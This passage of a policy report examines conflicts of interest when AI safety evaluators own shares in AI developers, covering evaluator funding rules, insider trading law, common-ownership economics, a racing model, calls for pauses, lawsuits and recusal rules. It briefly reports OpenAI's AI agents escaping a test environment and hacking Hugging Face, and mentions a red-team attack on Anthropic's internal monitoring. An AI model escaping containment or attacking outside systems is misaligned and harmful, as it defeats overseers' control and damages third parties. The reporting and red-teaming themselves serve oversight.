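METR says it takes no payment for its risk assessments and has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out donations by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. This policy is broader than the one METR described to Transformer in March 2026.

Some of METR's income may still come from Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says Tallinn backs that fund. METR gives no amounts, but the tie is probably weak because METR had many other donors and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*.

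Apollo Research also tests models for developers and generally charges them a market rate. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo says that it refuses payment that depends on the result, and any other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation.

On a plain reading, that last rule does not account for the rivalry effect. It would bar an employee with Anthropic shares from helping to evaluate Claude but not GPT-6, although a damaging finding about OpenAI might raise the value of those shares. The rule also applies only to shares held by individuals, not to any that Apollo itself might own. Apollo published only some details of its policy, so the full version may address both gaps.

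SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others. It says in each public report which arrangement applied. It also follows AEF-1, a standard it wrote with other evaluators. Under SecureBio's version, developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but can't use redactions to hide poor results. SecureBio must also say whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

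### How a stake could open or close doors

None of the METR cases shows an effect of share ownership, and neither do the FrontierMath and Mythos cases below. The argument that owning shares would affect access is based on incentives.

Suppose an evaluator with $50 million of Anthropic shares asks OpenAI for an unreleased model. OpenAI has reason to worry that the evaluator would profit from a damaging finding, or would use what it learned to decide when to trade. OpenAI could also use the shares as an excuse to avoid a test it didn't want. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a refusal was justified, and might never learn that the evaluator had asked.

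Access might be easier to get at Anthropic, because the evaluator's staff and donors would probably know people there. Personal initiative does matter, as when an Anthropic employee proposed the exercise in which a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring systems to find weaknesses. An evaluator that held Anthropic shares and received such an offer would have a research reason to accept it, but also a financial reason not to look too closely at what it left out. If Anthropic offered good data on how its models behave but none on its security, the evaluator could publish several careful papers on behaviour and never study security.

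The stake could also limit an evaluator's access at Anthropic. The company's revised Responsible Scaling Policy provides for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, which would rule out a shareholder. An evaluator with shares in Anthropic might therefore be welcome there for informal research, but disqualified from its formal reviews and unwelcome at OpenAI.

### Deep evidence on one developer, thin evidence on the rest

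Evaluation coverage is already uneven across developers, even without the effect of share ownership. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, all concerning models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three covered the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen), with no company involvement. All four of METR's 2026 reviews of developers' own risk reports were about Anthropic. This must be partly because Anthropic writes such reports and shows them to METR.

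In this invented example, two developers each have ten serious weaknesses. An evaluator with inside access finds 80% of them, and one working from public material finds 20%:

| | Actual weaknesses | Evidence available | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10 | Internal records and public material | 8 |
| Developer B | 10 | Public material only | 2 |

Both studies are sound, but a reader who compares eight weaknesses with two will think A is four times as bad. Readers can also err in A's favor. A may fix its eight weaknesses before the report appears and then advertise that independent experts have examined it, while B gets no such credit. A shareholder in A would prefer this second error and could encourage it by writing mostly about the fixes. Published grades can repeat either error if graders treat the two studies as equivalent.

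The evaluator can reduce the problem by reporting separately what it could have found about A from public material alone. In the example, it would report two weaknesses for each developer this way, and readers would see that the other six found in A came from its openness. The evaluator should also name the companies it asked for access and say what each refused, if its agreements allow that. METR's pilot let companies withdraw silently, which would have ruled this out for any that did.

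The acceleration study shows why investors may care about such work too. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. That is worrying if AI is hard to control, but attractive to anyone about to buy Anthropic's shares, which started trading two weeks after METR published the finding. Lorica notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. An evaluator with a stake could therefore have chosen a flattering number from a wide range, though a high number might not be the flattering one, since it might attract regulators as well as investors.

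### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A developer can also gain access to an evaluator's material. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to compare models. Epoch announced it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could also see the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

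Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In the comments on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the funder or its access to the data. He apologised and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later said it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts can be true if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not name it.

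These facts show that OpenAI could study the test and its competitors couldn't, which is enough to make a comparison suspect, though they don't show that OpenAI trained its models on the problems. Withholding 50 solutions was a sensible remedy because, if the two sets were equally hard, a model that did much better on the other 250 problems would look suspicious. But each of the 50 problems is worth two percentage points, so a small gap could easily be due to chance.

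Disclosure has since improved. By April 2026, Our World in Data (2026), a widely used statistics site, stated in its notes on FrontierMath scores that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. The dispute was about a contract, not shares, but an evaluator that owned OpenAI shares would have had the same reason to disclose them before anyone asked.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because of the model's hacking ability and gave selected organisations early access so that they could fix their software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It later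 extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It also released newer Mythos models only to vetted organisations.

Several of the 11 partners, or their parent companies, owned Anthropic shares by the time it went public in November, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These companies make or run software and equipment that much of the world depends on, which is reason enough to include them whether or not they owned shares, and Anthropic included Google even though it is a direct competitor. The list of partners is evidence that Anthropic could choose who saw a powerful model first, but not that share ownership influenced the choice.

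Safety researchers outside the programme relied mainly on Anthropic's own documents to learn what the model could do. A nonprofit that wanted to check those documents had to ask Anthropic for access, much as METR does.

### When an evaluator knows something the market doesn't

American law forbids people to buy or sell shares on the basis of material, nonpublic information when doing so breaches a duty of trust or confidence. The main provisions are section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC generally treats a trade as "on the basis of" information if the trader was aware of it at the time. A promise to keep information confidential can create the duty, so an evaluator that signs a non-disclosure agreement probably has that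 duty.

Insider trading can involve secrets from a company other than the one whose shares are traded. James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm advising a company that planned to buy Pillsbury, a food business. He bought Pillsbury shares and options before the bid became public, and in 1997 the Supreme Court held that trading on secrets taken from their source in this way can be fraud. An evaluator could be in a similar position if it learned under a confidentiality agreement that OpenAI's next model was far better than Claude, and then sold Anthropic shares. A court would still have to decide whether the secret was material to Anthropic's investors.

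Holding the shares while knowing confidential information is legal, because the rule covers only purchases and sales. But suppose the endowment sells $20 million of Anthropic shares two days before the evaluator publishes a report based on confidential records, and the price then falls 5%. The endowment has avoided a $1 million loss. It might have to repay that sum and pay a civil penalty of up to three times as much, and the people responsible could face criminal charges. If the report used only public material, the sale would be much less likely to break the law, but it would still look terrible.

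Anthropic's listing made this a practical problem for any evaluator that owns its shares, because the evaluator can sell them on any trading day once lock-up restrictions end. The problem wasn't entirely new, since METR's pilot study in early 2026 had already involved unpublished information from Google and Meta, both part of listed companies.

Organisations usually rely on some mixture of three precautions.

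- **An information barrier** keeps the people who manage the investments from learning what the evaluators know. American rules give an organisation a defence if the person who decided to trade was unaware of the information and the organisation had reasonable policies to keep it that way. A director who both reads draft evaluations and approves share sales would defeat the barrier, which is a common arrangement in a small nonprofit.
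- **A trading window** limits trades to set periods. Companies often open theirs shortly after announcing quarterly results, when their employees know less that the market doesn't. That timing may not suit an evaluator, because quarterly results rarely reveal what an unreleased model can do. Its window should open only once the information it holds is public or out of date.
- **A ban on trading** is the simplest precaution, but an evaluator with continuous access might then never be able to sell. It would avoid insider trading by keeping the very stake that creates its conflict of interest. Selling before the access begins avoids that trap, and blind management of the shares is another possible way out.

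METR already has much of what an information barrier requires. METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality. Unreleased models have animal codenames, and only the researchers on a given evaluation can see some outputs. METR also warns staff about forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. The published description doesn't mention share trading, though METR has a separate conflict-of-interest policy.

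A broad fund avoids most of these difficulties. If Anthropic makes up 2% of a fund that covers the whole stock market, a 10% fall in its shares lowers the fund by 0.2%, so a secret about Anthropic alone is unlikely to be material to the fund. The evaluator doesn't choose the fund's trades, and OpenAI has no special reason to refuse access to someone who owns a small share of every company in the market.

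A fund of listed AI developers is less safe. If Anthropic makes up half of it, a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price lowers the fund's value by 5%, so a secret about Anthropic could well matter to anyone buying or selling the fund. Some secrets would affect every developer. An evaluator that learned of an unpublished accident serious enough to cause a general pause in AI development would have reason to stop trading even a balanced sector-wide holding.

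## Sector-wide regulation and pauses

A pause is a halt or enforced slowdown in developing more capable AI models, by one developer or by all. If a pause, an audit law or a tax lowers every developer's value by the same percentage, a stake in one developer loses as much value as a sector-wide holding of the same size.

A holding across the whole AI sector therefore matters mainly when its owner decides whether to support sector-wide regulation or a pause, but someone invested only in Anthropic has just as much at stake in that decision.

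That comparison includes only the costs of a pause. A pause might also prevent an accident that wipes out every developer, and it might let developers avoid some of the risks they take only to stay ahead of each other. Someone with a stake in every developer could gain from that even when someone with a stake in only one would not.

### Owning all the competitors

Economists study this situation as common ownership, in which the same investors own shares in competing companies. Suppose an airline can raise its profit by $10 million with a fare cut that costs its rival $12 million. Shareholders who own only that airline gain, but an investor who owns equal fractions of both loses and would rather they left their fares alone.

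In the usual version of the theory, a manager who serves such investors maximises:

own profit + λ × rival's profit

Here λ (lambda) is the weight the manager gives to the rival. It is 0 if the two companies share no owners and 1 if the manager treats them as a single business. The fare cut is worth 10 − 12λ, so the manager makes it only if λ is below about 0.83.

The best-known test is *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* by Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), which used American air fares from 2001 to 2014. A few large fund managers, including BlackRock and Vanguard, owned shares in most of the big carriers. Azar and colleagues compared fares on the same route as common ownership changed, and estimated that fares were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. They also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another fund manager, which increased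 common ownership more on some routes than on others for reasons unrelated to air travel. This comparison also linked greater common ownership to higher fares.

Other economists dispute the result. The measure of common ownership combines data on shareholders with each airline's market share on a route. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, traced the link with fares to the market shares rather than to the shareholders. Market shares and fares can move together for many reasons, such as a competitor leaving a route. The original result also depended on assumptions about how much control shareholders had while an airline was bankrupt. Kennedy, O'Brien and colleagues (2017) used a different model of pricing and found no evidence that common ownership raised fares. It is also unclear how a fund manager's preferences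 would reach the people who set fares.

Even if the original estimate is right, common owners have little power over Anthropic, whose founders control the general shareholder vote. A nonprofit with a few million dollars in every developer can't make any of them slow down. The theory is more useful for working out what such a nonprofit would want. The nonprofit would have a financial reason to welcome an agreement to race less, much as a common owner of airlines would welcome higher fares.

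### A model of developers racing

In November 2026 the economist Li Gan published *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models how large the difference between racing and coordinating might be. The model has three AI developers in a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each developer uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses how much to use for capability research, and serves customers with the rest. A larger share for capability research ends the takeoff period sooner, but less than proportionally, because computing power doubles every six months regardless. Cutting that share from 50% to 25% delays the end only from 18 months to about 22.

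Danger comes from running a powerful model, which is risky every month it operates, and from training a stronger one, because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both risks. A slower developer therefore knows more when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. Slowing down helps only if the extra knowledge reduces risk by more than the extra time adds. A catastrophe caused by any of the three developers destroys the value of all three.

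The developers also compete for a commercial prize, which in the baseline makes up half of the industry's value at the end of the period. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning it. A one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals raises that chance from 33% to 55%. Each developer tries to maximise:

Payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

e^(−H) is the chance that the industry avoids a catastrophe, where H is the danger accumulated across all three developers. e^(−rT) reduces the value of money that arrives later, where T is the developer's arrival date in months and r is the discount rate, 0.25% a month. Π is the prize, p is the developer's chance of winning it, and B is what the developer is worth without it.

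Whether to slow down by one more month depends on how much the month would reduce the danger, H. If one rule binds all three developers, one of them wins the prize whatever the speed. Delay then only discounts the prize by 0.25%, so they accept any month that lowers H by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing developer slows down only if the month lowers H by about 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Its threshold is 7.5 points higher because it fears losing the prize, and another 0.5 points higher because it ignores the damage its speed could do to the other two developers' value.

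| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule for all, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

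Gan also tried a version in which every developer devotes 25% of its computing power to safety. The chance of catastrophe is then 53.6% if developers race and 4.1% under a common rule. The risk from racing falls less than one might hope because developers respond to the extra safety by putting more into capability research.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

Two of the model's inputs, that racing takes 18 months and that it carries a 75% risk, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model's outputs, the 69 months and the 5.8%, depend on guesses about how fast safety research makes AI safer. If safety research did not make AI safer, delay would only prolong the danger, and nobody in the model would slow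 down.

If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. That is still a large improvement, but the reduction is 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the risk is below about 12%, the assumed racing speed can be explained without a contest for a prize, because impatience and disregard for other developers' losses would already push developers past that speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe were 5% to 10%. Those surveys didn't ask people to assume a fast takeoff, so the right input for this model is probably higher, though nobody knows by how much.

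The model also works poorly for very short takeoffs. If the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest makes a 50% research share a stable choice. When Gan instead kept the contest at its baseline strength, the developers raced even harder, so the problem is more with the assumed research share than with the idea that competition speeds things up.

The share of the danger due to the contest between developers is less certain, because it depends on the order in which changes are made. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing it after making each developer count all the harm from its own research closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65%, and it falls to 44% when the full-speed risk is 25%.

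### From the model to a shareholder

Gan's common rule maximises the three developers' combined payoff. He writes about developers rather than their owners, but it is reasonable to infer that someone who owned an equal fraction of each developer would want the same thing, since their holding would be worth a fixed fraction of the combined payoff.

Putting Gan's baseline figures into the payoff formula shows where the owners' interests diverge. In the table, 100 is the expected value of each holding when all three developers race.

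| | Stake in developer A | Stake in a rival of A | Equal stakes in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A alone slows to the common-rule pace | 79 | 212 | 168 |
| All three follow the common rule | 332 | 332 | 332 |

When A slows down alone, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A's owner loses because A almost certainly misses the prize, while the broad owner gains because another of its companies wins the prize and everything is more likely to survive. A safety organisation that held only A's shares would therefore have a financial reason to oppose a pause by A, even when one with shares across the sector had a reason to support it.

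All three owners gain equally from the common rule. Broad ownership does not make an owner favor a pause that binds everyone more strongly, at least when the developers start from equal positions, but it does remove the fear of being the only one to stop.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the discount rate. Gan uses 3% a year, while Peterson used 15% to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations. At 15%, a month of delay lowers a holding's value by about 1.2%. The first month of slowing lowers H by 0.083 when the full-speed risk is 75%, by 0.017 when it is 25%, and by 0.0063 when it is 10%. A broad owner who discounts at 15% would therefore want some slowing in the first two cases but not in the third. The break-even full-speed risk is about 18% for this owner, compared with about 4% for one who discounts at 3%.

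### Costs and gains missing from the model

The largest omission is harm to everyone else. A shareholder can't lose more than the value of their shares. If an accident did $20 trillion of damage and wiped out a $3 trillion AI sector, the sector's owners would bear at most 15% of the total through their shares. Anthropic has told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). So an investor who considered only money would want less caution than the public should, even if they owned every developer.

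The financial argument for caution is stronger for disasters that people would survive, such as a cyberattack that leads governments to shut down the AI industry. The prospect of losing investments adds nothing to the reasons people already have to prevent AI from killing everyone.

Gan's model also leaves out chip makers and assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whether or not developers race. Real developers order more chips when they fear falling behind, so racing increases Nvidia's sales. Suppose a $100 million AI portfolio has $40 million in developers and $60 million in their suppliers. A rule for all developers that made them worth 20% more and their suppliers 15% less would cost the portfolio's owner $1 million. An organisation that holds shares across the AI sector may therefore have a financial interest in the race continuing, even if an owner of developers alone would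 want it to stop.

Gan's model leaves out some effects that favour slowing down. For example, developers that cut research have more computing power left for customers, but the model doesn't count the resulting revenue. But it also leaves out foreign rivals, which could take business from American developers during a domestic slowdown. A holding that included Chinese developers would recover part of that loss.

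Someone who owns a fund that tracks the whole stock market has different interests from someone who owns only AI shares. About 40% of the American stock market's value depends on optimism about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If a pause took 20% off that part and did not affect the rest, the fund would fall by 8%. But the other 60% consists of businesses such as banks, hospitals and shops, which would benefit from cheaper AI and suffer in an AI disaster, so the fund's owner would bear some of the harm that an owner of only AI shares could ignore.

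Finally, a nonprofit that must sell shares soon to pay salaries will get the market price, whatever Gan's formula implies. Investors who think catastrophe is unlikely will value AI shares less when a pause looks more likely. A director could believe that a pause would be good for the sector in the long run and still see next year's budget shrink on the day Congress announced one. That visible loss probably influences most organisations more than the expected long-run benefit.

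### Which owners gain from which pause

Unlike Gan's three developers, real developers don't start out in equal positions, and the design of a pause can determine who benefits. Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics of a slowdown worry it would entrench the leading developers just as others are trying to catch up.

This example uses the three invented developers from earlier, with A worth $1,500 billion, B $1,000 billion and C $500 billion, and assumes A also has the best model. The table gives guesses at how four kinds of pause would change the value of a $100 million holding, before counting any reduction in catastrophe risk.

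| Kind of pause | All in A | All in B | All in C | Sector-wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may train a stronger model than it has now | +$2.6m | −$19.0m | −$29.8m | −$10.0m |
| Nobody may exceed A's current level, but others may catch up | −$20.8m | −$2.8m | +$8.0m | −$10.0m |
| Only A must stop | −$12.7m | +$7.7m | +$4.8m | −$3.0m |
| A five-year halt postpones all income and spending | −$50m | −$50m | −$50m | −$50m |

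Under the freeze, the sector loses 10% of its value, but A's share of it rises from 50% to 57% because customers have no better model to wait for. A therefore gains slightly. A leader doesn't automatically profit from a freeze, since A would have lost value if its share had risen to less than about 55.6%. An organisation that owns A and supports a freeze may still be acting in its own financial interest, as it was with the licensing rule that shrank the sector.

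A ceiling at A's current level hurts the sector just as much but lets B and C close the gap. A's owner now has the most to lose, and C's owner gains. Two campaigners could both call for "a pause at today's level" and mean policies that favour different companies. A group with a stake should find out which policy it is being asked to endorse before deciding what its interest is.

In 2026, one developer faced something close to a pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Competitors could court its customers during the suspension. But officials soon made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, which would have reduced any advantage to OpenAI's shareholders.

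A long halt is bad for every owner of AI shares unless the danger is high. At a 15% discount rate, postponing all income and spending by five years halves a developer's value. Even if the halt removed all risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the sector, owners would gain financially only if that risk had been above about 50%. If the halt only cut the risk in half, the risk would have to start above 67%. For a one-year halt, these thresholds are 13% and 23%. A shareholder who holds one estimate of the risk can therefore have a financial reason to support a short pause and oppose a long one.

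### Calls for a joint slowdown from inside the developers

During 2026, people with large stakes in single developers began asking for a slowdown that would bind every developer. Axios reported that on June 4 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

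A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted only the option of a pause.

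On September 12 Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside each developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this whatever its competitors did.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made that difficult.
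3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and would have to find ways of verifying compliance.

He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordination would let developers take that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

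These positions fit the interests of people who own shares in one developer. In the calculation from Gan's figures, such an owner gains if every developer slows down and loses if only their own does. But an employee who feared a catastrophe and owned no shares would take the same positions, since stopping one developer leaves most of the risk in place. The statements therefore can't show whether money influenced anyone.

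Some employees made statements that were harder to explain by a wish to protect their shares. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced in September that he was leaving because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

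Amodei's own call is better evidence of sincerity than a competitor's complaint about him would be, because he, like each of Anthropic's co-founders, has more than $20 billion of shares. At a 15% discount rate, a one-year delay in all of the company's income and spending would reduce the value of his stake by at least $2.6 billion. The evidence would be stronger if the call had already cost him money, but it has not, and Anthropic listed its shares two months after he made it.

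The political scientist Dave Karpf made a similar point before the listing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that all of Amodei's proposals benefited Anthropic, which was then winning the race. Embedded evaluators are the clearest example, because Anthropic had already chosen to have them and would be asking the government to require them of others. Karpf also doubted that evaluators could stay independent while working beside Anthropic staff who earned several times as much. He noted that banks tolerate embedded supervisors because the government forces them to.

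Karpf overstates the case against a limit on speed. Such a limit could hurt the leader most if followers can copy its published work or if regulators let them catch up. Amodei's phrase about commercial advantage suggests he expects leading companies to keep their leads, which is more reassuring to Anthropic's shareholders than to those of companies that are far behind.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed putting the ideas into law, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He rejected stopping or pausing development altogether as infeasible and undesirable, and conceded that Anthropic's position at the front speeds up the whole field. An Anthropic shareholder could endorse all of this programme without expecting the company to give up that position.

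Developers' actions on a particular bill are more informative than their general statements about slowing down. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Bores is hardly neutral after the campaign against him, but anyone can check lobbying records and testimony. A safety organisation could similarly test whether its own support for a slowdown is sincere by asking whether it ever backs a specific limit that would cost it money.

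The federal government's objection was that China wouldn't pause. "We can't pause," said the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The White House accord that six companies signed on September 29 commits them to safety controls and audits but does not mention the speed of development. In Gan's model, it would therefore leave the race as it is, though the audits might make the race somewhat safer.

### Joint restraint as a possible cartel

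On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in federal court in California. They claimed the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their main evidence is the exchange of September 12.

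Public agreement with an essay is much weaker than a binding deal, and none of the four companies had visibly slowed down because of it. The suit still identifies a real difficulty. An agreement to improve products more slowly is what antitrust law exists to prevent, and the theory of common ownership predicts that broad shareholders would welcome one even if AI were perfectly safe. A safety organisation that has a sector-wide holding and campaigns for joint restraint could therefore be accused of wanting a cartel, an accusation that no owner of a single developer would face in quite the same form.

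The accusation is easier to answer if the restraint covers only dangerous research. Gan distinguishes standards for the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but notes that this doesn't prove an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one to start work. An organisation with shares across the sector could reasonably support the waiver and insist that it exclude prices, giving up some of the profit a cartel would bring.

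### The November lawsuit to stop five companies

On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California court under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a court order rather than damages. The order would stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models, a much stronger measure than pacing (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits argue that the companies can't control their systems, citing incidents such as the Hugging Face attack and warnings from the companies' own leaders.

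The suit is almost purely a threat to an investor with stakes in all five developers, but its effect on an investor in only one depends on what a judge might order. A freeze that left existing products on sale would favour the company that already had the best one. Mistral and the Chinese developers are not defendants, so they could carry on and take customers from all five.

The OpenAI Foundation is also a defendant, and its stake of roughly $220 billion gives it the largest interest of any nonprofit in the case. If a one-year halt would cut OpenAI's value by 13%, each percentage point of probability that a judge orders one costs the foundation about $290 million in expected value. With the same percentage drop, a safety group with $100 million spread across the sector would lose only $130,000 per point, so losing donations from employees of the companies being sued may be a greater risk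 to it.

The complaint also quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". If that means a 25% chance of losing every AI company, and a one-year halt would halve it, then at a 15% discount rate the halt would leave AI shareholders about 1.5% better off. Few investors appear to share those assumptions, and Amodei opposes a halt. But an Anthropic shareholder who accepts his estimate, and his view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, can't easily argue that a short industry-wide halt would be against shareholders' interests.

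## Deciding who must step aside, and from which decisions

Recusal means stepping aside from a decision because of an interest in its outcome. The United States government has long required officials who own shares to do this, and its rules treat shares in one company differently from a fund that invests across an industry. A safety organisation can use much of this approach, but the rules do not cover some of the ties that matter most in AI.

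### What American officials may own

Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids officials to take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The exemptions in 5 CFR part 2640, *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), apply differently to specific-party matters, such as a contract, and general matters, such as a rule for all meat packers. Broad policy, such as a safety rule for every employer in the country, is neither, and officials can work on it whatever they own. By that logic, New York's RAISE Act is a general matter and a reform of corporate tax is broad policy.

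The limits apply to the combined holdings of an official, a spouse and minor children:

| Holding | Specific-party matter | General matter |
|---|---|---|
| Diversified funds | No limit | No limit |
| Funds concentrated in the affected sector | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Listed shares in the parties | $15,000 | Does not apply |
| Listed shares in all affected companies | $25,000 | $25,000 in any one, $50,000 in all |
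| Unlisted shares | No exemption | No exemption |

These amounts come from the 2009 edition. Part 2640 was still in force in July 2026 (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 2640.101 Purpose*), but the government can change the amounts. In 2002, it raised the $15,000 limit from $5,000 (Federal Register, 2002). An organisation copying the figures should check the current edition first.

Suppose an official has $40,000 invested in AI. If it is all in Anthropic shares, she must stay out of a decision to buy Claude for her agency and out of drafting a rule for all AI developers. If it is in an AI fund, she can take part in both. This difference makes sense for the purchase, where the rivalry effect is what matters, and some sense for a rule that might affect some developers more than others. It makes no sense for a pause that cuts every developer's value by 20%, since either holding would lose $8,000.

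The limits also seem to be separate, so an official could hold $50,000 in AI funds and another $50,000 spread across AI shares and still help write the rule. A safety organisation would do better to add the two holdings together.

The exemption for diversified funds has no dollar limit, even when the funds hold a lot of AI stock. If about 40% of the American market's value depends on AI, as Axios reported, someone with $200,000 in a fund that tracks the whole market has about $80,000 that depends on AI. That is more than the stake of someone with $60,000 in an AI fund, who has to step aside. The exemption is still sensible, because nearly everyone with a pension has a stake like this, and a rule that excluded them all would leave almost nobody to decide.

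A rise in share price can push people over a limit even if they do nothing. A household's 160 Anthropic shares were worth $15,547 at the close on November 19 and $14,022 at the November 23 price, so the household would have been over the $15,000 limit on the first date and under it on the second. The Code of Federal Regulations suggests a standing order with a broker to sell whatever exceeds the limit. A nonprofit could more simply value everyone's shares once a quarter and keep anyone near the limit out of the relevant decisions until the next valuation.

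### The drug reviewer who owns a competitor's shares

One example in the regulation closely resembles the rivalry effect. A member of a Food and Drug Administration committee is reviewing Alpha Drug's new treatment for lung cancer. She owns $20,000 of shares in Mega Drug, which makes the only similar product and will lose sales if the committee approves Alpha's drug. She may take part because Mega is not a party to the application and her shares are worth less than $25,000.

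She would have to step aside if she held $26,000 of Mega shares. She would also have to step aside if she held $20,000 of Alpha shares, because Alpha is a party and the limit for parties is $15,000. So the regulation treats owning a competitor's shares as a conflict of interest, but a milder one than owning a party's.

That milder treatment is hard to justify for AI, where customers have only a few leading developers to choose from. In the invented three-developer example, A's shareholder lost 4% after A's bad grade, while B's shareholder gained 6%, so B's shareholder had more at stake per dollar invested. When a safety organisation grades one developer, it should therefore apply the $15,000 limit to shares in any developer. Apollo Research's published rule covers only a financial interest in the company under evaluation, so it would need a small extension.

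### Shares that belong to a charity

Officials who serve an organisation as a director, trustee or employee take on its financial interests as if they were their own. The exemptions for small shareholdings don't help them, because those cover only shares that the official's family owns. A separate exemption covers listed shares owned by certain tax-exempt organisations, with no limit on their value. The official must be an employee or an unpaid director, officer or trustee of the organisation, and must meet three conditions:

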